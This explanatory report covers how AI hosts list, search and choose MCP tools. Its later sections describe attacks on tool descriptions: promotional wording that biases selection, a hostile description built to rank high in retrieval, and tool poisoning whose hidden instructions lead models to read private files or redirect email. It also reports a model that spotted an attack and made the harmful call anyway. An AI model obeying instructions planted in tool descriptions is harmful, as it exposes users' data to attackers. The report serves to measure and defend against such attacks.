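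However well it reasons, no model can work out from "Gets weather data" that the readings may be an hour old, or from a vague description of a share-price tool that the end date should be a day later than expected. It can sometimes find out by experimenting, but that takes extra calls. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) found a similar effect with databases, where agents including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made an average of three to nine more tool calls per attempt when they had no descriptions of the data. Extra calls to a tool that reads a database take a little time and money, but experimenting with one that sends emails or issues refunds could do real damage.

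## How tools are found when there are too many to show

Tool definitions can quickly fill a model's context. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which five MCP servers, for services such as GitHub and Slack, supply 58 tools whose definitions take about 55,000 tokens. Hosts with this many tools often show the model only a few at a time. A tool's description then affects both whether the model is shown the tool and whether it chooses it.

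### What goes wrong with a long list

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, measured how many of Alibaba Cloud's tools fit into different models' contexts. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a context of 128,000 tokens, had room for 98 tools, and Gemini 3 Flash, with a million, had room for 774. An assistant for Alibaba's security service alone would need 921 tools. This works out to about 1,300 tokens per tool, compared with about 100 for get_weather. At PayPal, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), tool definitions took up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context, before any user had asked a question.

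Long lists also slow the model down. Qwen3-Max took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and write the arguments with 120 of the cloud tools in its context.

Accuracy also falls as the list of tools grows. On ToolBench, a public benchmark of web services, Qwen3.6-Plus chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. In another of the Alibaba tests, the share of requests that led to no tool call rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew. *JTPRO* compared lists of 500 and 1,000 tools and found that the longer list mainly hurt the choice of tool. When the models chose correctly, they still filled in the arguments well.

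Models have more trouble choosing a tool when there are many to choose from, and also when the tools are similar. Anthropic lists wrong tool selection among the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. A model can also call a general tool when it needs a more specific one. In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a list of 128 tools for a shop and a telephone company. Five of them were for specific order tasks, such as splitting a shipment. In 36.4% of the steps that required one of these five, the model called the general get_order_details instead.

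OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, but calls this "just a soft suggestion" and tells developers to test different numbers. Anthropic's current documentation page *Tool search tool* states that Claude gets worse at choosing tools when it has more than 30 to 50. Neither company gives the measurements behind its figure. A developer with 40 very different tools may well have less trouble than one with ten tools that overlap.

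### Ranking tools by similarity

A host can shorten the list by searching its tools before the model sees any of them. The usual method has four steps:

1. An embedding model converts the text of each tool, usually its name and description, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The host does this once and stores the results.
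2. When a request arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector.
3. The host compares the request's vector with every tool's vector and sorts the tools by similarity.
4. The host loads the definitions of the k most similar tools, and the model chooses among them in the ordinary way.

The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the request's vector q and the tool's vector t:

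cos(q, t) = Σᵢ qᵢtᵢ / (√Σᵢ qᵢ² × √Σᵢ tᵢ²)

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose that "What is the weather in Paris?" has the vector (3, 2, 0) and the host has four tools:

| Tool | Vector | Cosine with the request | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_weather | (4, 2, 0) | 0.99 | 1 |
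| get_forecast | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 2 |
| find_restaurants | (0, 4, 1) | 0.54 | 3 |
| send_email | (0, 1, 4) | 0.13 | 4 |

For get_weather, the calculation is (3 × 4 + 2 × 2) / (√13 × √20) = 16 / 16.12 = 0.99. If k is 2, the model receives only get_weather and get_forecast, not the tool for sending email.

An older alternative to embedding search is BM25, a formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) ranked sets of 100 tools both ways in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* An embedding model put the right tool first for 60% of requests. BM25 did so for 33%, because requests and descriptions often had few words in common. For example, the right tool for a request about "time dilation" was named reflect_notes. BM25 does better with product names and identifiers, which an embedding can fail to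 distinguish from similar ones.

### Found first, then chosen

With retrieval, the model can call the right tool only if the search finds it:

P(right tool called) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen | retrieved)

Showing the model more tools raises the chance that the right one is on the list, but tends to lower the chance that the model picks it when it is there. Repantis and colleagues measured both probabilities with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to choose one tool for each of 120 requests. BM25 ranked the tools, which came from a collection of 370 functions. In one arrangement, a small trained program decided how many tools to show for each request.

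| Tools shown | Right tool retrieved | Chosen when retrieved | Right tool called |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, varying by request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues emphasise the second factor, where the shorter list did better, but always showing five tools led to slightly more correct calls overall. The 93.1% and the 87.1% also come from different sets of requests, because each covers only those for which the search succeeded, and a short list succeeds mainly on the easy ones. On the 23 requests for which BM25 ranked the right tool second to fifth, a missing tool did more harm than a few extra ones. Claude chose correctly 60.9% of the time with five tools, compared with about 48% (62.3% × 76.8%) with the variable list.

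But a longer list can make models less accurate. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that their accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points when the number of retrieved items rose from 10 to 100, even though the search almost always found what was needed.

A sentence that helps a model choose the right tool can also make search less accurate. "Do not use it for forecasts or past weather" helps a model choose between get_weather and similar tools, but BM25 ignores the "not", so the sentence makes get_weather a better match for requests about past weather. The instruction to use get_weather "even if the user does not mention weather" covers "Do I need a coat?", but a word search for that question might never find the tool because the instruction doesn't mention coats. Adding "for example, to decide whether to take a coat or an umbrella" would help with both search and choice. Anthropic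 recommends including keywords that match how users describe their tasks.

A description made only of keywords has the opposite fault. "Weather, temperature, rain, snow, wind, forecast, climate" would turn up in almost any search about the weather, but the model would have to guess whether the tool covers tomorrow. The VGCO rewriting method avoids this conflict by keeping a separate summary for search.

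### RAG-MCP and later tests

An early test with MCP was Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of searching for relevant text and adding it to a model's prompt. Their system ranks MCP servers by similarity to the task and gives the model only the best one. On web-search tasks with the model qwen-max, it was compared with a simple keyword filter and with showing everything:

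| Method | Right server chosen | Average prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All servers shown | 13.62% | 2,134 tokens |
| Keyword filter | 18.20% | 1,646 tokens |
| RAG-MCP | 43.13% | 1,084 tokens |

Retrieval tripled the accuracy, but the system still chose wrongly more often than not. The prompt with all the servers had only about 2,100 tokens, so this comparison can't have involved thousands of full definitions. Gan and Sun also ran a stress test with between 1 and 11,100 servers, only one of which was suitable. With fewer than about 30 servers, the success rate was above 90%. Results were mixed up to 70 servers, and success was rare beyond 100. They describe this in one place as a test of the model's ability to choose from a long prompt and in another as a limit of their retrieval, so it is hard to know which failed.

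Later systems retrieve much better. The Alibaba Cloud gateway, a program that stands between hosts and MCP servers, runs an embedding search and BM25 side by side. It scores each tool by adding 1 / (c + rank) from the two lists, where c is a constant, so a tool that does well in either list has a good chance. With 3,616 cloud tools and 15 shown to the model, the results were:

| Search method | Right tool retrieved | Right tool called | Chosen when retrieved |
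|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and BM25 | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Embeddings only | 83.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% |
| Search model trained on ToolBench | 78.6% | 70.6% | 89.8% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. With the combined search, 1.8% of requests failed because the search didn't return the right tool, and 16.6% failed because the model chose a different one. Once the search is this good, a developer can gain more by writing descriptions that distinguish similar tools than by improving the search. The search model trained on ToolBench found nearly every tool on that benchmark but did poorly on Alibaba's catalogue, so a high score on one collection may not carry over to another.

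Some requests contained little more than the ID of a cloud resource, which no tool description could match. Li and colleagues at Alibaba rewrote these requests using rules based on knowledge of the company's products, which raised accuracy on them from 80.8% to 99.7%.

High retrieval scores are common in tests with small collections. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), the top three results from 121 MCP tools included a correct one for 97.1% of requests. Real users may be harder to serve. Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanMCP* that existing datasets lack realistic requests and make some benchmarks look more reliable than they are. Their dataset pairs each of 2,800 tools with several invented users, some precise and some vague. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) makes each of its 1,000 tasks harder by including plausible but wrong tools.

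Matching the user's words to tool descriptions can work poorly in the middle of a task. To return an order, an assistant first has to identify the customer, then open the account, then find the order. Each step needs a different tool, even though the user's request hasn't changed. In one test by Kher and colleagues, a Grok 4 model chose correctly in 62.4% of steps when it saw all 46 tools, but in 35.8% when it saw only the ten with the most similar descriptions.

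Their own system, TRACER, records the order of calls in past successful conversations. At each step it looks up which tools followed the same calls before, and ranks them mainly by how closely the current conversation resembles those earlier ones. With five of 128 tools visible, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 61.9% of steps, compared with 57.2% with the full list, and read 80% fewer tokens. In this test the researchers replaced any wrong call with the right one before the next step. Without these corrections, the model completed 58.3% of tasks with TRACER at its best setting and 58.2% with the full list, and at most settings TRACER did worse. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained up to 15.2 points. TRACER needs a record of successful conversations, so it can't help with a new tool that has only a description.

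### Letting the model search

In the systems above, the host or a gateway usually searches with the user's words. The model can also write the search itself, as *MCP-Zero* (2025) proposed. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) compared the two approaches on 46,984 web functions. When the model wrote the search, it defined the tools it would like to have, and the system looked for real ones that resembled them. This worked better when a task needed several tools, because the model had broken the task into parts. For a single tool, the user's words worked better, since they often contained a product name that the model's definition left out. Writing the definitions roughly doubled the cost.

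Anthropic and OpenAI now offer tool search in their APIs. The developer defers a tool by marking it with `"defer_loading": true`. The host still sends the deferred tool's full definition with each request, but the provider keeps some or all of that definition out of the model's context until a search finds the tool.

Claude at first sees only the search tool and any tools the developer has not deferred. It can search with ordinary words, which Anthropic's server ranks with BM25, or with a regular expression, a pattern of characters to match. Without its packaging, a search and its result look like this:

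```json
{ "name": "tool_search_tool_regex", "input": { "pattern": "weather", "limit": 10 } }

{ "tool_references": [ { "tool_name": "get_weather" } ] }
```

The server then inserts the full definition of get_weather into the conversation so that Claude can call it. A search returns up to five tools unless Claude sets a different limit, and the developer can defer up to 10,000 tools.

OpenAI's search differs in that the model sees some information about every deferred tool, or the group it belongs to, from the start. *Tool search* recommends grouping tools into namespaces or MCP servers, which OpenAI's models have mainly learned to search. The model sees each group's name and description and loads functions from the groups it needs. If the developer defers a function on its own, the model still sees the function's name and description, so deferring it saves only the space its argument schema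 would take.

| What the developer defers | What the model sees before the search | What the search uses |
|---|---|---|
| Any tool, with Claude | Nothing | Name, description, argument names and field descriptions |
| Functions in a namespace or MCP server, with OpenAI | Name and description of the group | The model's choice of group |
| A single function, with OpenAI | Name and description of the function | The model's choice of function |

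The argument schema, which had the largest effects when Li, Qiao and Gao compared similar tools, therefore does not affect the first step of OpenAI's built-in search. It can, however, help Claude find a tool.

The two levels also explain OpenAI's advice to keep namespace descriptions short and function descriptions detailed. The model reads the namespace description with every request but the function description only after loading the function. The namespace description still has to cover everything in the group. If a namespace described as "Current weather and forecasts" also contains a pollen tool, the model may never load that tool when a user asks about pollen, however good the tool's own description is. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions per namespace, which makes it easier to write a short description that covers them all.

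A model that sees no mention of a weather tool might also tell the user that it can't check the weather, without searching for a tool that can. Anthropic suggests naming the available categories of tools in the system prompt and keeping the three to five most used tools loaded. Giving a service's tools a shared prefix, such as "github_", lets one search find them all.

In Anthropic's example from November 2025, tool search cut the context used from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 before any work began. In the company's internal tests with large collections of MCP tools, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's post does not give the number of tools or tasks. The newer model scored higher with the full list and gained less from the search, as GPT-5.4 gained less than its smaller version from TRACER.

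Both providers add the loaded definitions later in the context, so the cached computation for the earlier part of the prompt can be reused. Searching adds a step, and Anthropic advises against it for fewer than ten tools, but it can save time when the list is long. Alibaba's gateway offers search as an ordinary MCP tool. The average time to choose a tool there fell from 55.7 seconds with 372 tools in the prompt to 6.2 seconds with 15 search results.

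Searching more than once also helps. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search over several turns reached an F1 score of 0.573 with 4,000 tools, compared with 0.496 for ordinary retrieval. With 8,000 tools, the Qwen model's score fell to 0.520 and ordinary retrieval's fell to 0.415.

Coding assistants have adopted deferred tools quickly. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven assistants, reported the technique only in Claude Code in the paper's April edition, but in several others by July. OpenAI's Codex defers MCP tools by default. Hermes defers them only when their definitions would take up more than 10% of the context. A server's developer may therefore not know whether a model will see a tool's description in a full list or only after a search.

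### Calling tools from code

Some hosts let the model write a program that calls the tools. Anthropic's version turns each tool definition into a Python function. To find the warmest of three cities, Claude could write:

```python
temperatures = {}
for city in ["Paris, France", "Lyon, France", "Nice, France"]:
    result = await get_weather(location=city, units="celsius")
    temperatures[city] = result["temperature"]
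print(max(temperatures, key=temperatures.get))
```

The program makes three calls, but only the name of one city enters the model's context. Anthropic reports that average token use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297, and that accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

Here the model has to write `result["temperature"]` before it has seen any result, whereas in ordinary tool calling it can look at a result before deciding what to do with it. Describing the format of what the tool returns is therefore more important, and Anthropic advises developers to do so.

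Code can also replace the tool list. An experimental mode in the coding assistant OpenCode gives the model a single tool that runs scripts, and the scripts can call any MCP tool in the catalogue. The model then needs some other way to learn which tools exist and what they do.

### Agent Skills

Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic introduced, apply the same idea to instructions. A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference material. The file starts with a short header:

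```yaml
---
name: storm-report
description: Writes a report on storm damage for an insurance claim. Use when a user needs evidence of past weather.
---
```

A skill's instructions follow its name and description, and can run to thousands of words. OpenCode, for example, lists only the name and description of each skill, and the model calls a tool to load the rest. As with a namespace, a vague description can keep the model from ever reading the instructions. Unlike a tool definition, a skill needs no argument schema, so the model has even less information when deciding whether to load one.

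Public marketplaces offer more than 100,000 skills. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) checked 238 popular ones for 26 faults derived from published writing advice, and found at least one fault in over 99% of the files. A file needed only one of the 26 faults to be counted, so that figure alone is little evidence of how well the skills work. The researchers also found that skill authors rarely remove such faults in later versions.

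## What happens when descriptions come from strangers

Anyone can publish an MCP server. Models use a tool's description to decide whether to call it, and the person who writes that description usually wants the tool called. If the seller charges for each call, better wording can earn as much as improving the tool. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that promotional wording could divert roughly a quarter of a million dollars a year among web-search servers alone, though the estimate relies on guesses about how many users pay and how often they search.

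A seller can abuse a description in three ways:

| Abuse | Example with get_weather | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting a tool that works | The text calls it the best weather tool | The user gets an answer, but equally good competitors lose calls |
| Making false claims | The text promises forecasts, but the tool returns only current conditions | The call fails, or the user gets a wrong answer |
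| Hiding instructions for other actions | The text tells the model to do something unrelated to weather, such as sending a private file | Harm can follow even if the model never calls get_weather |

### Promotion by trial and error

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) automated the search for names and descriptions that make models choose a tool more often. A language model proposes a new name and description, receives the share of calls that went to the tool, and tries again. The argument schema stays the same. The researchers used ten tasks with five real web services each, wrote 100 requests per task and shuffled the order of the tools.

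Over ten rounds, the average selection rate rose from about 20%, an equal share, to between 34% for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for DeepSeek's chat model. These figures come from each tool's best round on the same requests, so they somewhat overstate what a seller could expect on new requests. Most of the gain came with the first rewrite. With DeepSeek, the selection rate still reached about 60% when the seller knew nothing about the competing tools or the users' requests.

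A seller doesn't need the automation. A fixed set of promotional sentences, adapted from the experiments of Faghih and colleagues, did better than the automated method on five of the six models and reached 89% with Grok 3 Mini. Names also had some effect. When two identical tools differed only in the number at the end of their names, Qwen2.5-7B chose the one ending in 1 in 72.6% of trials, averaged over both orders of the tools.

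*MPMA* compared blunt and discreet advertising on eight kinds of MCP server. Each promoted tool had five competitors, so an equal share of calls would be 16.7%. One sentence of blunt praise won the promoted tool every call in nearly all combinations of server and model. Discreet advertising won it 92% of calls with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% with DeepSeek-V3, 74% with Qwen3-235B, 63% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% with GPT-4o. The most effective discreet style imitated an expert's recommendation and won at least 95% with every model except GPT-4o. The researchers assumed the 16.7% baseline without measuring it and used only ten requests per server, so list order or chance could explain the small increase with GPT-4o.

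They also tested a market in which six of eight time servers used some form of promotion. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini always chose a server with a plain description, while GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose a promoted one. The test was very small, but Li, Qiao and Gao saw a similar pattern with fuller descriptions.

### Getting past the search

When a host searches for tools first, a hostile description has to rank high in the search and then get the model to choose its tool. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed that one description can do both. They added one hostile tool to collections of 199 and 9,650 legitimate ones, without using knowledge of the search method, the model or the users' exact requests. An embedding search then passed the five best matches to the model.

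With GPT-4o, the search always found the hostile tool in the smaller collection, and the model called it for 96.4% of requests. In the larger collection, the search found it 95.1% of the time, and the model called it for 85.1% of requests. Across eight models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was between 70% and 100%.

The description needed text that ranked high in the search and text that got the model to choose the tool. Text written only to rank high put the tool on the list every time, but GPT-4o called it in 5% of trials. Commands alone also did poorly, because the search seldom found them.

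The models in this experiment saw only tool names and descriptions, so a model may be harder to mislead if the host also shows it the argument schemas.

### False claims from ordinary sellers

Descriptions can become misleading even without an attacker. *Toolflation* built markets from ten real Amazon data tools and ten for Instagram. It first ran every tool on 30 products or accounts to find out which of 360 questions each tool could answer. Language models then rewrote the descriptions over many rounds, solely to get their tool selected more often. The coding agents choosing the tools were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol.

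All five seller models added claims their tools did not live up to. With four of them, the buyers still got answers about as often as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools, and the buyers chose by list order instead. The share of Amazon questions answered dropped from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%.

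The buyers did not see the tools' real names or schemas. If they had, they might have noticed that a tool for reading reviews was unlikely to return a product's specifications, so a real market might work better.

### Instructions aimed at something else

Security researchers call it tool poisoning when a tool's description contains hidden instructions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, added poisoned tools to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases. In each case, the poisoned tool didn't have to run, because its description was meant to make the model misuse a legitimate tool, for example to read a private file or redirect an email.

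Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Attacks that changed one argument of a call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Reasoning raised the success rate for the Qwen3 models, from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the attack's instruction.

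Some newer models are much more resistant. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tried 45 attacks on 18 models, each connected to an honest server and a hostile one. An attack generally counted as successful if the model read a planted secret file or made a call that contained the secret or the attacker's address. These are some of the results:

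| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer models were not always safer. The rate for Mistral Large 3 was 43.7%, twice that of its predecessor. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model pointed out the attack and then made the harmful call anyway.

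Success rates from different tests are hard to compare. Against DeepSeek-R1, 70.9% of the attacks in *MCPTox* succeeded, but only 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's did. They also based their attacks on published techniques, which developers may have used in training, so a low rate doesn't show that a model would resist an attack written specifically for it.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to agents and found a more modest improvement between older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). In five conditions where attacks relied on a tool's wording, their average success rate fell by 13 to 18 percentage points in three and stayed the same in the other two, at 36% and zero.

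The software between server and model gave almost no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli found that attacks succeeded 24.2% of the time with LangChain, 24.1% with LlamaIndex and 25.3% with OpenAI's interface alone. None of the 12 set-ups they examined checks what a tool description contains. The rate was lower with Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because that library rejects duplicate tool names, which some of the attacks relied on.

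The researchers reported such problems to four organisations, which all declined to treat them as faults in their own software. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on MCP information exactly as it arrives. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.

### Rewriting the seller's text

A host can have one model rewrite each description in neutral language before another model chooses a tool. Sneh and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment by Faghih and colleagues. Without the rewriting, models called the promoted tool up to 6.5 times as often as the original. When the descriptions were rewritten, models called it slightly less often than the original, by a factor of 1.18.

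The defence was weaker against their automated method. These are the average selection rates of the promoted tools, where an equal share is 20%:

| Model | Automatic edits | After paraphrase | Edits tuned against the paraphrase | Fixed sentences | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 82% | 49% | 60% | 69% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 38% | 56% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74% | 63% | 68% | 76% | 38% |
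| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 45% | 89% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 27% | 34% | 38% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 34% | 47% | 61% | 33% |

Part of the remaining advantage may come from the names, which the automated method changes but the paraphrase does not. The method also favours claims that sound factual, which a rewriting model cannot check. If a description falsely lists forecasts as a feature, a neutral paraphrase will repeat the false claim.

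Rewriting the descriptions takes a moderate amount of compute, since the host needs only one extra model call per description and can store the result. But the rewriting model might also remove useful advice, such as when to choose the tool.

*TRUSTDESC* (2026) goes further by ignoring the seller's text and generating a new description from the tool's code. The researchers tried it on seven published attacks, and none of the malicious or misleading wording appeared in the new descriptions. This method could also catch false claims, but the host needs the code. A company that runs its server remotely may not publish it, and even if it does, the host can't easily tell whether the server runs the same version. A seller can also try to influence the new description through function and variable names in the code, a tactic the researchers tested.

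### Why filters miss so much

Hostile descriptions are hard to filter out because they can have exactly the same form as honest ones, which also contain instructions. The improved get_weather description, for example, includes instructions on when to use the tool, when not to use it, and what to ask the user after an error.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks tool descriptions for instruction patterns, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected only 20 of their 45 attacks and flagged nine of 125 honest descriptions from public servers. Six of those nine had only recommended another tool on the same server, as in "Use read_text_file instead". A host could flag only references to tools on other servers. This rule would probably remove some false alarms, but it would still miss attacks that name no tool.

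Language models were no better at detecting advertising. In *MPMA*, five models were asked to find suspicious tool descriptions. They flagged 37.5% of those with blunt praise and 10% of the unedited originals, but at most 5% of the subtle advertisements, which had been revised repeatedly to avoid suspicion. Such a filter would reject some honest descriptions and miss most of the subtle advertisements.

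Shi, Yuan and colleagues tested two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. In the smaller collection, models still chose the hostile tool for 99.7% of requests under one defence and 96.7% under the other, probably because its description read like an ordinary account of a suitable tool. Detectors based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, missed at least six of the seven hostile descriptions written in natural sentences. Sneh and colleagues found that promotional descriptions were on average less surprising than the originals, so a filter for surprising text would be more likely to flag the originals.

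### Checks by the host and the user

On its page about tools, the Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to distrust annotations from untrusted servers but does not apply this rule to descriptions. A host could hardly ignore descriptions, because the model needs them to choose a tool. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person can always refuse a call. It recommends that hosts make clear which tools the model has, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the arguments before sending them.

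Showing the arguments matters because a poisoned description often works through a tool the user already trusts. A request to approve send_email looks normal, and only the recipient's address reveals the attack. Confirmation does little against promotion, since the user sees an ordinary call to a weather tool and has no reason to object. Confirmation requests also interrupt work, and someone who approves dozens of calls a day will probably stop reading them. None of these experiments measured how many attacks users would catch.

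Review before installation has a different gap, because a server can change a description after the user has approved it. The protocol lets servers announce changes to their tool lists, but a hostile server can make changes without announcing them. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning, in which the host stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved definition and raises an alarm if a later version doesn't match. Pinning takes little computation, but every legitimate correction then needs another review, and it doesn't help if the description was hostile from the start. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well it works.

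They also recommend lists of approved servers and cryptographic signatures on definitions. A signature shows who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the text is true. Strict lists would shut out unknown developers with good tools.

Data from outside the description, such as test results, can counter false claims directly. In *Toolflation*, a buyer that always picked a tool able to answer would have succeeded on 98% of the Amazon questions, compared with 89% for agents reading the vendors' original descriptions. Finding out which tools could answer took 300 test runs for ten tools. A marketplace could collect this data from ordinary use instead, but a new tool would start with no record, and sellers would have a reason to fake good results.

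Stating each tool's privilege and cost, as in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, can also help. In an open market, however, the host or a registry would have to supply those facts, because a seller could understate them.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose choosing at random among suitable tools. This removes much of the reward for promotional descriptions, but false claims could still get an unsuitable tool included.

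### Descriptions as a safeguard

Tool descriptions can also protect users when a server isn't malicious but its code has security flaws. For example, it might run a command hidden in a file name. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that only 7% of the descriptions contained any security guidance. The paper's system, SpellSmith, adds warnings about dangerous inputs and about requests the model should refuse. It can also prompt the model to reconsider each call before making it.

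They tested GPT-4o with 792 malicious requests aimed at known flaws:

| Text added to the description | Successful attacks | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| General security warning | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Warning about the likely flaw | 6.7% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as a warning about the right one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model more cautious in general. Having the model reconsider without any warning worked better than the best warning alone, though it adds a step to every call.

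The main results do not include how often the more cautious model refused legitimate requests. Such refusals could be a considerable problem for tools that run commands or query databases. The method also depends on the server and the tool's provider being trustworthy, so it does not protect against a provider who writes a hostile description.
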